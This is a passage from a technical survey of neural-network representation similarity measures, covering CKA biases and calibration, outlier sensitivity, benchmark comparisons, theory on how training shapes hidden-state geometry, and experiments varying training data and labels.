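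Choosing the highest CKA score from many layer pairs inflates the result more when there are fewer inputs. In the simplest case, each layer's hidden states vary along a single direction, and CKA is a squared correlation. With 50 inputs, unrelated layers then have an average CKA of 0.02, but the highest of 1,000 independent scores is about 0.2. With 1,024 inputs, the average is 0.001 and the highest is about 0.01. Layers in the same network resemble one another, so a search over 1,000 real pairs involves fewer than 1,000 independent comparisons. Deeper models have more layer pairs to search and are often wider too, so this inflation often adds to the width effect.

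### Debiased CKA and calibration by shuffling

Much of CKA's chance score comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, since every input has a positive inner product with itself in every network. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero and replaces each HSIC term in the CKA formula with an estimator that averages zero for independent data:

HSIC = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀKL1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

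K and L are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two perform the centring. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the debiased score can range from −1 to 1, so a small negative value is normal for unrelated networks. This correction applies only to CKA, and it doesn't account for a search over layers.

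Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer a correction for any similarity measure. It has four steps.

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Put all K + 1 scores in order and find the threshold τ, the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
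4. Report the calibrated score, max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0), where s_max is the measure's highest possible value, usually 1.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes a calibrated score of 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.55 if the threshold is 0.11. In the example with half the variance shared and 4,096 units, the raw CKA is 0.85 and the average chance score is 0.80. Using that average as the threshold gives (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, the true value. The actual threshold is slightly above the average, so the calibrated score would be slightly lower.

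When researchers report only the highest-scoring pair of layers, they need to calibrate that maximum score itself. To do so, they shuffle the inputs in the same way for every layer of one model, recompute the scores for all layer pairs and record the highest, then repeat. Gröger and colleagues tested this on pairs of synthetic models with between 2 and 128 layers of independent random numbers. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum stayed stable. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem.

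The researchers tested the basic method on independent data from Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. Raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The method found similarity between unrelated datasets no more than 5% of the time, the limit set by α = 0.05. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When they added heavy noise to the signal, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6 and calibrated scores fell nearly to zero. Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, which is good evidence for both corrections because they work in different ways.

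The recommended minimum is 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, because each shuffle only rearranges a Gram matrix already in memory. Procrustes takes more computation because every shuffle needs a new singular value decomposition.

The threshold also rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88) in a family of real image models that differed only in width, with 1,024 images used throughout. In vision and language models, calibration removed most of CKA's apparent rise with model capability, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained.

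Calibration assumes that if the networks were unrelated, any input could equally well have been paired with any other. This fails for grouped data, such as many frames from each of a few videos, so researchers have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups. A calibrated score of zero also doesn't prove that two networks are unrelated, because a weak similarity can fall below the threshold. Similarity that comes from the inputs also remains after calibration, because shuffling removes it only from the shuffled scores and not from the original score.

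### Outliers and dominant directions

Davari and colleagues showed how a few points can control CKA. They took a copy of a centred cloud, moved some of its points a distance c in one direction and left the rest, a fraction ρ, where they were. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / v) · √PR.

Here m is the mean position of the points that did not move, v is the average squared distance of all points from the centre, and PR is the original cloud's effective dimension. When the shift is very large, the copy's Gram matrix reflects little except which of the two groups each point belongs to. The limit therefore depends on how much that grouping contributed to the original Gram matrix.

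The formula also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. Consider an example with 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 50, and one point that starts at a typical distance from the centre and moves outwards while the other 9,999 stay still. CKA falls to 0.7 when that point is about 38 times the typical distance from the centre, and eventually drops below 0.001. Procrustes is less sensitive to the outlier because it gives less weight to large directions. Its similarity s is still about 0.94 when CKA is 0.7, but it also falls as the outlier moves farther, towards a limit of about 0.01.

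A large group of points can lower CKA without moving nearly as far. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement inside each cube didn't change and the two groups stayed separate, yet CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. As the distance grows, the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell, except with a narrow kernel.

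They then repeated the experiment with the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, moving the representations of a whole class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, while the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. The distances between classes had changed, and a measure of geometry should register that. But it would be wrong to conclude from the low CKA that the two versions carry different information about the classes.

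The same weakness lets researchers choose a network's CKA scores almost at will. Davari and colleagues trained a network further to keep its outputs the same while making the table of CKA scores between its layers match a target picture. The tables then showed recognisable images of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another run, they made all the layers score as similar to one another, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. A plot of the hidden states from that run showed that training had pushed part of a single class away from everything else.

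Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of these changes, but some do arise naturally. They cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who studied large networks in which long runs of layers had high CKA with one another. The cause was a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

Measures that use only the order of distances are much less vulnerable to outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tested several measures on clouds in which 98% of the points stayed the same and the rest became outliers. How much outliers can distort a rank-based measure depends on their share of the points, not on how far away they are. If 2% of the points move far away, for example, each remaining point loses about 2% of its neighbours on average, and neighbour overlap stays near 0.96. But rank-based measures can miss real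 changes in distance, as the stretched square showed.

### Similarity among the inputs

Davari and colleagues also compared three networks with the same design. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one had memorised random labels for them, and one was untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, even though the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. Similarity among the images probably explains much of the high CKA, as it does for the score of 0.99 that Cui and colleagues reported for randomised networks.

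Cui and colleagues correct for input similarity by subtracting it from each network's Gram matrix. The result may not be a valid Gram matrix, so they remove any negative eigenvalues before computing CKA as usual.

Cui and colleagues tested the correction by checking whether an ImageNet-trained network scored as more similar to each of 50 CIFAR-10-trained networks than pairs of randomised networks did to each other. They randomised the networks by either adding heavy noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA distinguished none of the 50 trained pairs from the noisy networks and 28% from the shuffled ones. Corrected CKA distinguished all 50 in both cases. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ, since the two datasets contain different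 classes.

The correction made the biggest difference when the inputs came from different sources. Cui and colleagues trained copies of a multilingual language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentence pairs, then compared each copy with the original model. They expected training on a language less like English to change the model more, and they judged similarity by how easily a classifier could tell the language from English. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA, the opposite of what they expected, and 0.92 for corrected CKA. For four styles of image, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.90. It barely improved predictions of how much two image classifiers would differ in performance on corrupted photographs (0.139 before and 0.145 after).

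The method assumes that input similarity adds proportionally to each Gram matrix, which becomes less plausible deeper in a network. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the input's helped in deep layers, but this discards everything the earlier layers did, so the result no longer describes the network's overall behaviour.

### Features that share units

A score can also be too low. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving features overlapping directions. Two networks with the same features could then get a low score because they combine those features differently.

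Suppose two networks with two units each represent the same three features, which are independent, equally variable and rarely active together. In network A, the first unit goes up for feature 1 and down for feature 2, and the second unit responds to feature 3. In network B, the first unit responds to feature 1, and the second goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3. You can usually tell from either network's hidden state which feature is active. Yet linear CKA between them is 0.6 and the Procrustes similarity s is 0.75, because features that point in opposite directions in one network are perpendicular in the other.

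*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives general formulas for how superposition lowers the RSA, linear CKA and linear regression scores of networks with the same features. These scores depend on how the networks arrange their features as well as on which features they have.

One possible remedy is to compare features rather than units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on toy models and found that similarity scores typically rose when the learned features replaced the original units. Linear regression scores between image networks, and between image networks and brains, rose similarly. This approach depends on the autoencoder finding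 the features that the network uses. It also doesn't compare the hidden-state geometries themselves, which differ when two networks arrange the same features differently.

### Tests with a known answer

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on how well the measures match independent evidence of how similar two networks are. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, gets this evidence by measuring what networks can do. It compares CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted canonical correlation, which gives more weight to the directions that contribute more to a layer's output.

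One test used BERT, a language model with 12 layers. The researchers deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, and checked how well a linear classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 80% before any were deleted, and guessing would give 50%. They counted the damage as detectable once the damaged layer's distance from the intact one exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models with different seeds.

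| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Canonical correlation also did badly on another test, where it rated layer 7 of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar to each other than layer 7 was to any other layer of the same model. CKA could tell layer 7 of another model from layers 4 and 10 of the same one, and Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five apart.

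The researchers then ranked many networks by their distance from a reference network and checked whether the ranking matched differences in accuracy. When the networks varied in seed and layer, the rank correlation on film reviews was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for canonical correlation. When they varied in seed and deleted components, it was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for canonical correlation. Procrustes had the highest correlation in only one of the six language tests, but it was always close to the highest and had the best average, 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA. On image networks, CKA scored slightly higher than Procrustes, 0.307 to 0.303.

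In some tests, all three measures correlated only weakly with accuracy. For language models pretrained and fine-tuned with different random seeds, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on two sets of unusual sentences. For image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlation with accuracy was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. So two networks can look equally similar to a third and still differ in how they handle unfamiliar inputs.

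*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks with different seeds. Three more use groups of networks trained in deliberately different ways: on random labels, on data with a planted shortcut to the right answer, or on altered examples. A measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether layers become less similar as the distance between them increases.

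The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for the image network ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity is related to neighbour overlap, and divides the number of neighbours two networks share by the number of distinct neighbours on their two lists. Scores for the prediction and layer tests are rank correlations. Scores for the group tests measure precision, and equal 1 when every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair.

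| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Procrustes | ResNet18: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Planted shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
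| Altered training examples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

No measure was best in all three domains. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, was the best choice for images. Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain, which fits the earlier finding that it is dependable but seldom the best.

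Preprocessing mattered about as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale the clouds to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with random labels, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. On the predictions of a graph network, the version with rescaling scored 0.63 and the version without it scored −0.18. A cloud's size evidently carries information about some differences between networks but obscures others.

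Klabunde and colleagues tested only classifiers, and mostly their last hidden layers. They also caution that networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside, which would make the "known" answer wrong. Both benchmarks, like the layer-matching test of 2019, rank networks that share an architecture. They therefore don't show whether scores are comparable across architectures, which is a larger gap when judging the effect of architecture.

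## What theory says training fixes and leaves free

If an invertible linear map V is applied to a network's last hidden state h, changing the output weights from W to WV⁻¹ keeps the output the same, since (WV⁻¹)(Vh) = Wh. Success at a task therefore can't by itself determine the distances between hidden states. If separately trained networks still have similar distances, something else about training must have caused the similarity.

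### One function, two geometries

Suppose the task is to reproduce two input numbers. Network A triples the first number on the way into its hidden layer and divides it by three on the way out. Network B does the same with the second number.

| Input | Hidden state in A | Hidden state in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
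| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | (0, −1) |

The matrix V with 1/3 and 3 on its diagonal turns A's hidden states into B's. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but their linear CKA is only 72/328, or 0.22, and their Procrustes similarity s is 0.6. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. With a stretch of a instead of 3, CKA is 2a²/(a⁴ + 1), which is 0.02 at a = 10.

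*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines models that score each label by the inner product of the input's final hidden state and a vector for that label, as most classifiers and language models do. In a language model, the labels are the possible next words. If two such models assign identical probabilities to every label for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The result requires hidden states and label vectors that span the whole space, which takes more labels than hidden dimensions. GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and a far smaller hidden layer, can easily meet this condition, but a ten-class classifier with 512 hidden units can't.

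Nearly identical probabilities guarantee even less about hidden states than identical ones do. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that gave each input the same most likely label but arranged the other labels differently. As they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the hidden states never rose above 0.001, even though this measure ignores differences that an invertible linear map can remove. The divergence gives little weight to improbable labels, so rearranging them in a confident model barely increases it.

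Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional final layers also arranged the classes differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, although their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18. Their predicted probabilities were not nearly equal, however, with a divergence of about 1.1.

### The freedom left in nonlinear networks

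Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the values before this step changes which of them become zero, and later layers generally can't undo that. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show what freedom remains in networks with one hidden layer. The symmetries they study change the hidden states by adding, duplicating or rescaling units.

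Adding a unit with no outgoing weight doesn't change the output, but the unit's activity still enters the Gram matrix. Duplicating a unit can reproduce the example above, because nine copies, each with a ninth of the original outgoing weight, contribute as much to the Gram matrix as the original unit with its activity tripled.

The range of possible geometries grows with width. Theiss and colleagues measured the similarity of two geometries by correlating the off-diagonal entries of their Gram matrices. A ReLU network can be widened until its geometry correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen geometry, without changing the function it computes. This holds as long as no evaluation input is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one. For 100 evaluation inputs, 4,949 units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function are enough.

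That theorem concerns which networks can exist, not which ones training produces. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. Ordinary training had produced a geometry organised by digit, and producing the elephants required a separate optimisation.

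In practice, greater width may make networks more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers with layers of 16 to 256 units, using twenty seeds for each width, and the final hidden states of the wider networks were more similar across seeds. Wider layers allow more geometries, so training must favour a small subset of them.

### How training selects a geometry

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse this selection in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. They first consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product WE. Then E changes at the rate −WᵀG and W at the rate −GEᵀ, so EEᵀ and WᵀW both change at the rate

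−(WᵀGEᵀ + EGᵀW).

Their difference, EEᵀ − WᵀW, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. In network A, it is 9 − 1/9 ≈ 8.89 in the first direction and 0 in the second. A network that starts with those values and learns to reconstruct its inputs perfectly must end with the threefold stretch, no matter how many examples it trains on. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs with independent random initial weights almost surely have a CKA below 1. Their upper bound on the probability of a CKA near 1 depends on the initial weights and the evaluation inputs, but not on the training sample.

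Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes this freedom. The squared weights of network A add up to 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1 ≈ 11.1, while those of a network that passes both numbers through unstretched add up to 4. The penalty therefore favours the unstretched square, which can still be rotated. Tying the weights, so that W is always the transpose of E, has the same effect.

Simulations were consistent with this account. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs passed the tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, tied weights or very small initial weights, pairs passed reliably at sample sizes of 4,096 or more.

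Real networks only partly matched the theory. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of CIFAR-like pictures, and compared the hidden coordinates that feed a linear output layer. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances and neighbours, as predicted. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, where the researchers had predicted unreliable agreement. Small initial weights had worked as well as weight decay in the autoencoder, but they worked less well here. The evidence is thus stronger for weight decay than for initialisation as the main source of differences in trained networks.

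Braun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two-layer linear networks trained on any task. Among networks that fit the data equally well, those with the smallest total squared weights share one Gram matrix, which depends on both the inputs and the targets. If we instead minimise the combined size of the hidden states and the output weights, the Gram matrix is the matrix square root of the Gram matrix of the targets as the network fits them.

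Networks of this last kind also withstand random noise in their weights best. Good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs do not determine a particular geometry, so two networks can generalise equally well and still have very different distances.

Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, may also favour some solutions over others. Its finite steps act approximately like a penalty on the average squared gradient. Stretching a hidden layer shrinks the gradient for the weights on one side and enlarges it for those on the other, so the penalty is smallest at one particular stretch. *Neural Thermodynamics* used this effect to prove a result that Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in detail in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They place a deep linear network between two fixed invertible matrices that represent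 the rest of the architecture. At the minimum that the penalty favours, every hidden layer has the same geometry up to rotation and overall size, regardless of the network's width and depth or any invertible linear transformation of the inputs.

The theorem requires noise in the training labels that is independent of the inputs, and it fails under gradient flow or if one network's labels undergo a linear transformation. It also fails with weight decay, which makes a network's geometry depend on the form of its inputs. Ziyin and Chuang compare networks whose inputs differ by a linear transformation, so weight decay makes their geometries differ. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues, who find that weight decay makes the geometry of different runs more similar, because their runs all receive inputs in the same form.

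In a simplified case with D layers, an input transformation Z and a target map T, weight decay gives layer i the hidden states T^(i/D) Z^((D−i)/D) x. In a four-layer network, the exponent of Z falls from 3/4 at the first layer to 1/4 at the third, while the exponent of T rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Early layers therefore depend more on the form of the inputs and later layers more on the task.

### What contrastive learners recover

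Another line of theory derives the geometry from statistics of the data. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar hidden states to items that occur together and dissimilar ones to items that don't. In their idealised case, the inner product of two items' hidden states becomes, up to a constant,

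log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. For items that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 2.08.

If photographs and captions were each a complete, one-to-one record of the same events, these ratios would be identical for both. An image model and a text model with enough data and flexibility would then learn the same geometry, whatever their architectures. Real captions omit most of what a photograph shows, so the argument applies only approximately at best. *Reality and Practice* also objects to the philosophical reading of this result, because the learner recovers a co-occurrence statistic of the data, which may not be a model of an underlying reality.

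The choice of contrastive objective matters too. Shi and colleagues compare InfoNCE, a widely used objective, with the spectral contrastive loss in a model with finitely many items. With unlimited data, InfoNCE recovers the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, while the spectral loss recovers the ratio itself. If D is a squared distance under InfoNCE, the corresponding squared distance under the spectral loss is

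2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every input keeps its nearest neighbours. But the largest is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of 4 times, and CKA stays below 1 however much data both learners receive. Changing the InfoNCE temperature, by contrast, only rescales all the distances, at least for temperatures up to t.

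In simulations of this model, none of 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order of all distances among eight inputs at 268 million examples, but 94 did at 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed at a trillion examples.

The prediction failed in trained networks. With 500,000 CIFAR-5m images, even the nearest neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral runs. An order-preserving curve explained a median of only 15% of the mismatch left after a straight-line fit, and almost none in the researchers' re-analysis of released vision and language models. The theorem shows that changing the objective can alter CKA while leaving neighbours intact, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between these networks.

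### Class labels and neural collapse

For classifiers, the labels alone can determine the last layer's geometry. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse, which appears when training continues well after a classifier has fitted its training set. The last layer's hidden states for all training images in a class converge towards a single point. With C equally common classes, the centred class averages become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two.

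Braun and colleagues' result gives the same geometry in a simple case, where the network exactly fits targets that have a one for the image's class and zeros elsewhere. The targets' Gram matrix then has ones for pairs of images in the same class and zeros for all other pairs. If the classes are equal in size, the matrix square root of this Gram matrix has the same pattern, and centring gives equally spaced class averages.

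Two fully collapsed networks with the same classes would have a CKA of 1 on their training images, whatever their architectures. If they were trained on different labels, CKA would be much lower. For example, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 also form 20 broader groups of five. If one network collapsed onto the classes and another onto the groups, the first network's geometry would have 99 dimensions and the second's would have 19, all shared with the first. CKA would then be √(19/99), or 0.44. For labels that are statistically independent, such as shape and colour in a set containing every combination equally often, CKA would be 0.

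These predictions cover only the last hidden layer of classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. Collapse is weaker on new images, and earlier layers can retain much more within-class variation. A next-word predictor usually can't collapse in this way, because the same context can have several plausible continuations.

### Shared structure in text

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why translated sentences should look most alike in the middle of a network trained to predict the next word. The paper uses artificial sentences generated from a hierarchy in which an abstract symbol expands into two more specific symbols, and so on down to words. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and vocabularies. The best possible predictor works upwards from the words to the abstract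 symbols, reaching the shared rules midway, and then back down to the next word.

A separate eight-layer transformer was trained on each language. The neighbourhoods of translated sentences were most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages shared more of the hierarchy. In models trained on both languages, this similarity appeared only with enough training sentences to learn the shared levels.

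Two languages could have similar neighbourhoods without sharing coordinates. In a single network trained on both, a linear classifier fitted to one language worked on the other only if the training data included enough mixed-language sentences. When the proportion of these sentences was cut to a tenth, the network needed about ten times as much data.

This is good evidence that structure in the data can create similarity without any shared training sentences, although all the networks had the same kind of architecture and the same objective. But the theory doesn't derive the distances from training. Doshi and colleagues settle the scaling that V leaves open by assuming that each layer stores its conclusions linearly and that information fades by half at each layer after its use. They chose that rate because it matched the trained transformers best.

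### Hard tasks and minimal networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, task difficulty is the main factor because a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. A ReLU unit counts as "used" if its input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer depends on its output. If two networks match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, every used unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to scaling, because a ReLU bends at zero and no invertible linear map can remove the bend. For such networks, if a task needs at least 600 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the units must match.

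Another theorem assumes minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates or cancels what others do. If such networks match at the final layer, they also match at every earlier layer compared, except for a set of weight values so small that weights drawn at random would almost never fall in it. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and no one has established that real networks are close to minimal.

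Two networks can have perfectly matching units and still have a low CKA. If both contain the same two units, but one has nine copies of the first and the other has nine copies of the second, their CKA can be 0.22, as in the opening example. *Contravariance Theory* proposes removing such duplicates and differences of scale before comparing Gram matrices.

Theiss and colleagues object that developers usually build larger networks for harder tasks, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink as difficulty increases. In response, *Contravariance Theory* cites the continued improvement of larger networks at language prediction, which suggests that they use much of their extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and researchers still need to prune networks or retrain narrower ones to measure what proportion of the units is used.

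### Predictions for experiments

The theories predict different results when an experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

| Theory | New architecture | New training data | New task or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow in a linear autoencoder | Not covered | More data does not bring runs together | Not covered |
| Stochastic gradient descent in deep linear networks | No effect | An invertible linear change of the inputs has no effect | Transformed labels change the geometry |
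| Co-occurrence | No effect if the network is flexible enough | The geometry follows the co-occurrence ratios | A new contrastive loss changes distances but can preserve their order |
| Neural collapse | No effect on the last layer | New images with the same balanced classes leave the class averages equally spaced | New labels change the last layer |
| Shared hierarchy in text | Not covered | Middle layers agree if the data share abstract structure | Not covered |
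| Contravariance | Units still match if both networks are minimal | Matters through the difficulty of the task | Harder tasks produce more matching units |

Architecture plays no major role in any of these theories, but most of them exclude its influence by assuming that the network can reach an ideal solution. A network with limited width, data or training time may fall well short of that solution, and its architecture may then affect which solution it reaches.

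## Experiments that change the training data or the task

Several groups have trained networks with the same architecture on different data or tasks, then compared them on a common set of inputs. The results depend partly on whether those inputs resemble the training data.

### Shared examples and shared classes

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same design on datasets that overlapped by a controlled amount. They used ResNet-18 (an image classifier), a variational autoencoder for images, and nanoGPT (a small language model). They ran each image experiment with ten seeds and each text experiment with six.

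In the first set of experiments, both networks learned the same classes from equally large training sets that shared a fraction α of the examples in each class. CKA rose with α in almost every setting, both on familiar kinds of input, such as CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and on unfamiliar ones, such as handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. Some autoencoders were exceptions, which the researchers attribute to the models' small capacity.

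This experiment changes the data only narrowly. Even at α = 0, when the two networks share no training images, both have learned from CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and trucks. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing particular examples. A network trained on photographs could differ far more from one trained on drawings.

In the second set, each network learned a fixed number of classes, and α was the fraction of classes the networks shared. Li, Vu and colleagues call this task overlap, but networks that share classes also share pictures, so changing α changes both the data and the task. For the language models, "task overlap" meant the number of text collections the models shared. Varying this number changed the training data but not the task, because every model was trained to predict the next token.

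CKA rose with α here too, except on familiar test images for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In those cases, CKA fell as the networks shared more classes. The researchers used t-SNE to plot the CIFAR-100 hidden states in two dimensions. The plot ran from about −95 to 95 on each axis at α = 0.8, and from −50 to 50 at α = 0.2. They argue that the wider spread made the networks differ more, which lowered CKA.

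That explanation is doubtful, because CKA ignores the overall size of a point cloud and the scale of a t-SNE map has no fixed relation to the original distances. The choice of evaluation images may be a better explanation. The images in the t-SNE maps came from the classes both networks had learned, and there are four times as many of these classes at α = 0.8 as at α = 0.2. If the CKA scores used the same images, the number of classes tested changed with α. Keeping that number constant would show whether the fall is real.

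### Same pictures, different labels

Hermann and Lampinen had already separated the effect of the task from that of the data in 2020, using their synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. A linear classifier could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, and could decode shape and texture well above chance. Training made the labelled feature easier to decode and the other features harder, though rarely impossible.

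All the networks began with some information about every feature, and each task then strengthened one feature at the expense of the rest. This helps explain why networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. The comparison used synthetic images of the same kind as those in the training set.

In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros containing two clues to the right answer. A single linear layer could extract the easy clue, but the harder one required a nonlinear calculation. A network trained to report both clues had nearly the same geometry as a network trained to report only the easy one. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score because they share an easy feature, even when only one of them has learned a harder feature.

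Li, Vu and colleagues built a larger dataset on the same principle, ColorShapeDigit800K. Each image has one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours. Both networks in a pair trained on the same images, and only the labels differed. The last column of the table gives the CKA that complete neural collapse would produce on the training images if every combination of shape, digit and colour were equally common.

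| Labels for one network | Labels for the other | Number of classes | CKA under complete collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 | 0 |
| Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 | 0.09 |
| Shape and digit | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Shape and colour | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 | 0.10 |
| All three | All three | 800 and 800 | Up to 1 |

The 0.09 is 7/79, the fraction of dimensions shared by two networks that have only shape in common. Eighty equally spaced class averages span 79 dimensions, and seven of those separate the eight shapes.

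Measured CKA rose with label overlap, even on unfamiliar images such as CIFAR-10 photographs. Since the images were identical, the labels must have caused the rise, and this is the clearest result in the study. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Li, Vu and colleagues treat the middle rows as an overlap of 0.5, but under collapse the overlap would be close to zero. The number of classes also increases down the table, from eight or ten to 800. Comparing two networks both trained on shape alone would have shown how much of the rise came from label agreement and how much from the number of classes.

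### Is task more important than data?

Li, Vu and colleagues compared the three kinds of overlap by calculating how much the level of each reveals about the CKA score, a quantity called mutual information. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels on identical images, and 0.747 when classes and examples overlapped together. These results may mean that task matters more than data, but they do not establish it.

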